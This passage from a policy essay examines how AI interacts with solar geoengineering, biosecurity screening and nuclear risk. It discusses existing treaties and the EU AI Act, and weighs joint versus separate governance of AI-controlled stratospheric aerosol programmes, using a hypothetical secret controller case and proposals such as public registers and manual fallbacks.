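Small gains could matter if a project has many steps. A beginner with a 50% chance of completing each of five independent steps has about a 3% chance of finishing. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing rises to about 17%, more than five times as high. At the lower end of the range, the chance at each step falls to 37% and the chance of finishing to less than 1%. The trial is therefore reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it does not establish how much AI helps, and today's models are considerably stronger.

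### Screening and medicine

The same abilities help the people who guard against biological weapons. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening programs failed to recognise them. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

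The researchers told the software's makers about the weakness before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, though a few dangerous designs could still get through. As with HAWK, the people who found the weakness gave the defenders time to act. But the screening companies had to repair a system already in use, while HAWK's designers could withdraw one that nobody used.

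AI also helps researchers find treatments. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to design two antibiotics that worked against drug-resistant bacteria in mice. Better medicines and faster vaccines could reduce the harm from an outbreak, whether it began naturally, by accident or in an attack. But a new antibiotic still has to pass years of trials in people, and attackers would not have to wait for a regulator to approve a harmful design.

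Here too, AI has a one-way effect that can raise or lower the risk. It already has a clear effect on what people know, but not on what they can physically do. This supports the earlier guess that AI would speed up SAI modelling far more than outdoor experiments.

### How the climate case differs

| Pair | Strongest evidence so far | Time to respond when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cryptography | Flaws that AI has found in real systems | Months or years to replace a method |
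| AI and nuclear weapons | War games, surveys and past false alarms | Minutes |
| AI and biotechnology | Tests and trials with beginners | Days or weeks in an outbreak |
| AI and SRM | Climate simulations and expert opinion | Months to restart injections |

SAI affects the climate slowly, so people would have months to overrule a faulty SAI controller, whereas NORAD's officers had minutes in 1979 to decide whether an attack was real. But the controller's errors would also be harder to notice. The officers knew within minutes that their screens were wrong, while a shift in rainfall caused by the controller's error could go unnoticed for years. People would therefore need to set limits on the controller in advance instead of waiting for an alarm.

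A large SAI programme would also be much easier to detect, because it would need a fleet of aircraft that outsiders could see. An AI company found the attack on HAWK privately in 60 hours, and a small laboratory can look like any other. AI is therefore unlikely to give anyone a secret ability to cool the planet, although it might give someone a secret way to read messages or find submarines.

Finally, SAI would affect the whole world even when it worked as intended. A bank can protect much of its own data by changing its encryption, and a country can vaccinate its own people, but no country could leave the shared climate. Cryptographers also gain confidence in a system by letting thousands of strangers attack it before anyone has to depend on it, and AI has made that testing faster. AI can also help find flaws in models of SAI, but a full programme could not be tested on a small part of the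 climate first, so its first complete test would be its actual use.

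## Should the technologies be governed together?

Nobody could fully test an SAI programme before using it, so its safety would depend heavily on who reviewed the plans and what they could demand. Governments have some rules for climate intervention and others for AI, but they wrote each set without the other technology in mind, so an AI system that steered an SRM programme would fall largely outside both.

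### The rules that exist

The oldest of these rules is the ENMOD Convention of 1977, which governments negotiated after the United States seeded clouds over South-East Asia to wash out enemy supply routes. It bans military or other hostile uses of environmental modification whose effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. SAI's effects would easily meet this threshold, because the negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean about a season. But the convention does not restrict peaceful uses. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, expect any state that used SRM to deny hostile intent, though they suggest that reckless disregard for harm to others might count as hostile. A complaint would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries best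 able to run SAI, have vetoes.

In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision X/33, which asks governments not to allow geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. Small scientific studies in a controlled setting are exempt. The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2024 (Hassan, 2024, *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*). Many people call the decision a moratorium, but it is not legally binding, and the United States has never ratified the convention. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, argues that several member countries are allowing experiments that could breach the decision.

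The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI according to its use. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help keep road traffic or the electricity supply safe. Their makers must manage risks, keep logs, account for people's tendency to trust machines too much, and make sure that people can override or stop the system. An SAI controller ought to meet all these requirements, but climate intervention is not on the high-risk list. The European Commission can add new uses only within the areas already listed, so to add SAI it would have to argue that SAI is critical infrastructure.

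The Act also exempts military AI and AI built solely for research, and an operator might describe an early SAI programme as research. The Act can apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. If a foreign AI system controlled the release of particles that spread over Europe, a court might well decide that Europeans were not "using" the system's output.

Other treaties cover some of SAI's side effects, but none of them deals with the software that would run a programme.

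| Rule | What it could cover in an SAI programme | Would anyone examine the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| ENMOD Convention | Hostile use | Only as evidence of intent |
| Biodiversity decision X/33 | Harm to ecosystems | No |
| Ozone treaties | Damage to the ozone layer | No |
| Treaty on long-range air pollution | Acid rain from the sulfur | No |
| UN climate treaties | Almost nothing | No |
| EU AI Act | The controller, not the cooling | Only if it counts as high-risk |

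Lawyers disagree about how serious this is. Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*, question the common claim that international law leaves SRM ungoverned. Alemanno and Sugiyama (2026), in *Regulating the Unthinkable*, explain their distinction between a gap, where no rule or institution covers a harm, and a deficit, where a rule exists but some states stay out or nobody enforces it. On this view, the rules on ozone and biodiversity mainly have deficits, while no rule or institution covers harm from an AI controller.

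States also have a general duty to prevent significant harm to other countries, whatever tools they use, so a government could not excuse a damaging injection by blaming the software. But a country that lost rainfall would have to prove that SAI was the cause, which might take a decade or more.

### The case for joint governance

Wiener and colleagues argue that governments tend to focus on one "target risk" and neglect how their policies affect other risks. They want reviewers to list all the effects of each option, weigh them together and look for options that reduce several risks at once. For example, they cite an estimate that 1°C of cooling in 2080 would prevent about 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year, while thinner ozone and acid pollution would cause about 26,000. That ratio is about 15 to one, compared with about 100 to one in the work that Parson and Keith cite, so even when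 the estimated benefits far exceed the harms, the ratio can depend heavily on the assumptions.

According to Alemanno and Sugiyama's summary, SRM critic Duncan McLaren objects that such comparisons usually set an ideal SRM programme against a realistic failure to cut emissions. AI could worsen this bias if analysts assumed that the controller would always work. A fair comparison would include the harm from a controller that cooled one hemisphere too much.

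Wiener and colleagues mention AI only in a list of risks that societies face. Their reasoning supports including an AI controller in the review of an SRM programme, because the controller's faults are side effects like any others. It does not show that one treaty should cover both chatbots and aerosols. Low's call for precautionary rules that cover several technologies goes further, but it depends on coalitions for which there is still little evidence.

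Even for SRM alone, Wiener and colleagues would start by getting existing bodies to share information and fill the gaps between them, rather than by creating a single regulator. For example, the World Meteorological Organization might assess the risks while the ozone and climate treaties managed them. They warn that one comprehensive body could be slow, concentrate power and magnify its mistakes.

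### Objections to a joint body

When a single body governs both technologies, one mistake can be enough to let a dangerous plan through. Suppose a body overlooks the danger in such a plan 20% of the time. If two independent bodies must both approve the plan, they both overlook the danger only 4% of the time. But requiring two approvals also blocks more safe plans. If each body wrongly rejects 20% of them, a safe plan has a 36% chance of being rejected by at least one. The extra protection disappears if each body checks only its own half of the plan and the danger lies in how the halves interact.

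A joint body could also have too much to do. AI regulators have thousands of products to deal with, while there may never be more than a few SRM programmes, so the AI work would probably crowd out the SRM work. A joint panel could avoid this by considering only AI systems that control a climate intervention, which at present exist only in simulations.

Delay is harder to avoid. A comprehensive body would need a new treaty, and the United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and withdrawn from it twice. Coordinating existing agencies is quicker. The United States has regulated biotechnology this way for about four decades, though people still argue over whether to replace the arrangement with a single law. A few months of review would matter little to an SAI programme meant to last for decades, but an urgent security fix for its software could not wait that long, so a panel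 would need a faster procedure for fixes.

The panel might also come to serve the companies it was supposed to oversee. Alemanno and Sugiyama note that the debate over climate intervention is mostly confined to a small community of scientists, policymakers and investors. Even fewer people understand both SRM and AI, and many of them may work for the companies under review. But a regulator that oversees only one industry can be easier for that industry to dominate. To limit industry's influence, the panel could recruit from outside both fields and publish its members' financial interests.

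Finally, a dispute over one technology could hold up an agreement on the other, a familiar danger of issue linkage. Something similar happened within climate policy in November. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that the UN conference in Antalya ended without its main decision after the European Union, the Marshall Islands and other countries objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The hosts could still launch the voluntary pledge on clean power for data centres because it did not need everyone's consent. Governments could similarly protect rules on AI-controlled SRM by adopting them as a separate text.

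### Separate rules, shared lessons

Regulators can learn from one another without sharing an institution. A useful comparison with SAI is the gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, so it can spread quickly through a wild population. Researchers hope to use it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. As with SAI, one country could act alone and its neighbours would share the effects.

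A gene drive copies itself and may be impossible to recall, so regulators must find serious flaws before the first release. The particles used in stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) disappear within a few years of the last flight, so regulators could correct some mistakes later, but they would have to monitor SAI for decades and plan how to end it safely. AI regulators would need to review each system repeatedly, because a company may update its software every few months and a one-time licence would soon be out of date.

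The rules on gene drives also provide a model for consent. In 2018, the parties to the biodiversity convention called on governments to consider releasing gene-drive organisms only after a case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, with the consent of the indigenous peoples and local communities affected. Decision X/33 requires an assessment before small geoengineering studies but does not mention consent.

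Francis and Lenzi (2026), in *Governing SRM Research for Legitimacy and Justice*, argue that SRM research needs special oversight because it has more in common with other high-risk research than with ordinary climate science. As Alemanno and Sugiyama explain their reasoning, the institutions in charge of this research also shape how the whole world responds to climate change. People therefore need to take part as equals, including those whose view of the problem experts tend to dismiss. Francis and Lenzi want people to take part when an entire research programme is planned, not just before each experiment. By that standard, even early consultation on the SCoPEx balloon alone might have been too narrow.

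Likewise, if officials have already chosen a temperature target, inviting the public to comment on the AI software leaves people with little to decide. The main weakness of shared lessons is that nobody has to follow them, and each regulator can still overlook a fault that lies partly in the other's field.

### The proposed non-use agreement

Some scholars oppose having any SRM programme. In *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement*, Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022) argue that the current political system cannot govern planetary SRM inclusively and fairly. Under their proposal, governments would stop funding the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents and promise never to deploy it. They would also oppose treating it as a policy option in international institutions.

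*Who opposes solar geoengineering*, a page on the campaign's website, reports that more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed an open letter supporting the agreement by January 2026. *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* describes support from African environment ministers and the European Parliament. But governments have struggled to agree on anything about SRM. Lazard's collection mentions two resolutions proposed at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which passed.

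The newest argument for the agreement is legal. According to the University of Amsterdam, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors say that precaution normally means restricting an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For SRM, they argue, nobody can safely obtain that evidence, because only full-scale use would reveal the effects on the climate. They would therefore ban outdoor experiments but leave ordinary atmospheric research unrestricted. The UN Environment Programme, by contrast, considered further research under global oversight prudent in a May assessment, though it found SRM not currently viable.

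Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors are right that no small test could settle questions about regional rainfall. They are less convincing about how particles form and grow, which a small experiment could help show without noticeably affecting the climate. A better argument against such experiments is the familiar one that research makes the technology more likely to be used.

Precaution can also support the other side. *Geoengineering the precautionary principle and the search for climate safety* (2025) points out that people first proposed geoengineering as a precaution they hoped never to need. Alemanno and Sugiyama describe a similar conclusion by Davies and Vinders, who studied EU law and found that the precautionary principle can inform a decision to use SRM or not, but cannot determine which is right.

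Another criticism is that a country that avoids SRM research may be less able to judge what others are doing. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, concludes from its scenarios that countries without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position, even if they only want to prevent deployment. Its project receives funding from ARIA, which also funds outdoor experiments, but the point is reasonable. A country would learn from atmospheric research how to detect particles, but probably not how to assess an SAI controller.

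The two camps agree more about deployment than about research. Legal Planet's *Should there be a non use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023) finds that most academics on both sides oppose deployment, especially by companies, and that Make Sunsets drew criticism from all sides. A ban on commercial deployment might therefore win much wider support than a ban on experiments. It would also exclude some of the companies most likely to keep their controllers secret.

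### A small programme with a secret controller

Suppose four countries, one of them an EU member, plan to cool the Earth by 0.1°C for ten years. They would inject roughly a million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, at 30° north and 30° south. A company's AI controller would set the amounts each month, and the company would keep the controller's code and training data secret. The contract would let the coalition enlarge the programme later.

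Stopping such a small programme would not cause termination shock. But the programme's effect on the climate would be hard to see, because the global temperature can change by 0.1°C from one year to the next by chance. Ten years without problems would show that the controller could maintain a layer of particles, but not that it could safely manage a much larger programme. The coalition might still cite those years as a reason to expand the programme.

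Under today's rules, aviation authorities would check the aircraft, and scientists working under the ozone treaties could assess damage to the ozone layer. The coalition would tell other governments that its purpose was peaceful. But probably nobody outside the coalition could insist on examining the controller.

Suppose governments had set up a joint panel of climate scientists and AI specialists. The panel could demand confidential access to the code, run the controller with several climate models and feed it false measurements. It might ask what would happen if a volcano erupted in the third year and the haze blinded a satellite instrument, as Pinatubo's did in 1991. A controller that mistook the missing data for a thin layer of particles would inject more when it should inject less. The panel could find this fault because it would test the software together with models of the atmosphere.

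The panel could also require an exit plan. The experts who worked on the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios found SAI defensible only alongside faster emission cuts, and the Centre's report also calls for a credible way to stop. But technical reviewers might give too little weight to whether anyone outside the coalition had agreed to the cooling. The coalition could also ignore the panel unless coalition members had promised to wait for its approval.

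Separate regulators could probably start sooner than a joint one. Climate scientists would examine the injection plan and assume that the controller would carry it out correctly. AI specialists would check that the controller was secure and met its specification. Each group could demand changes in its own field, but the volcano fault could easily pass both reviews if the specification did not mention eruptions. A shared checklist would help only if somebody had already thought of that fault.

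Countries in a non-use agreement would reject the programme without reviewing the controller. If the EU member had signed, it would have to leave the coalition, which might lose money and airfields, but the other three countries could continue. The signatories could then protest and monitor the stratosphere, but might hesitate to demand safer software in case this looked like consent. Refusing patents would not reveal the code either, and might encourage secrecy, because a company has to publish an invention to patent it. Alemanno and Sugiyama describe a proposal by Cheng for special rules on SRM inventions outside the ordinary patent system, and such rules could require disclosure.

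A narrow joint panel handles this case best, because the fault lies between the two fields. The panel would not need authority over AI in general, but governments would have to promise not to begin, enlarge or substantially alter a programme until the panel had reported. A non-use agreement protects better against gradual expansion, but only by countries that join and keep their word.

### Measures that help under any approach

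Wiener and colleagues recommend regular international assessments and an open system for monitoring SRM activity, two steps they think both supporters and critics of SRM could accept. That is probably too optimistic about the assessments, since supporters of a non-use agreement do not want international bodies to treat SRM as an option. Monitoring is easier to agree on, because both a ban and an SRM programme would require it.

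Joint exercises would cost little and would not commit anyone to SRM. In the crisis simulations that ARIA funded, participants playing governments exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and often overlooked the scientists. Laybourn, Cox and colleagues ran exercises in late 2026 on a sudden global climate risk with security experts, policymakers and humanitarians (*Gaming Overshoot*, 2026). Organisers could add AI regulators and a fault that affects both AI and climate intervention. One of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios would suit this well. In it, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the claim. The organisers could give one side an AI forgery and the other a faulty AI reading, and measure how long the officials took to check them.

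Operators and researchers should also disclose how they use AI in SRM. A public register could list each system's goal, the company behind it, who can change it, and whether other operators rely on the same model. It should also record updates and when staff overrode the system. Research funders and journals could require much of this now, without a treaty. Companies could show sensitive code to inspectors in private, but the goal should be public because it determines whose losses the system takes into account.

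Any SRM programme should also have a manual fallback that its staff have practised. They might run the programme without AI for one month a year, using a written injection schedule and independent measurements. They would not have to match the AI's performance, because an SAI layer thins slowly and a simple schedule that kept it roughly steady would leave time for repairs. If the staff failed the test, the operator should not enlarge the programme until they passed.

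Countries that reject SRM would have no programme to practise on, but they could hold a similar drill for monitoring. If an AI system flagged a suspicious cloud of particles, analysts should be able to check the raw measurements themselves before their government accused anyone.
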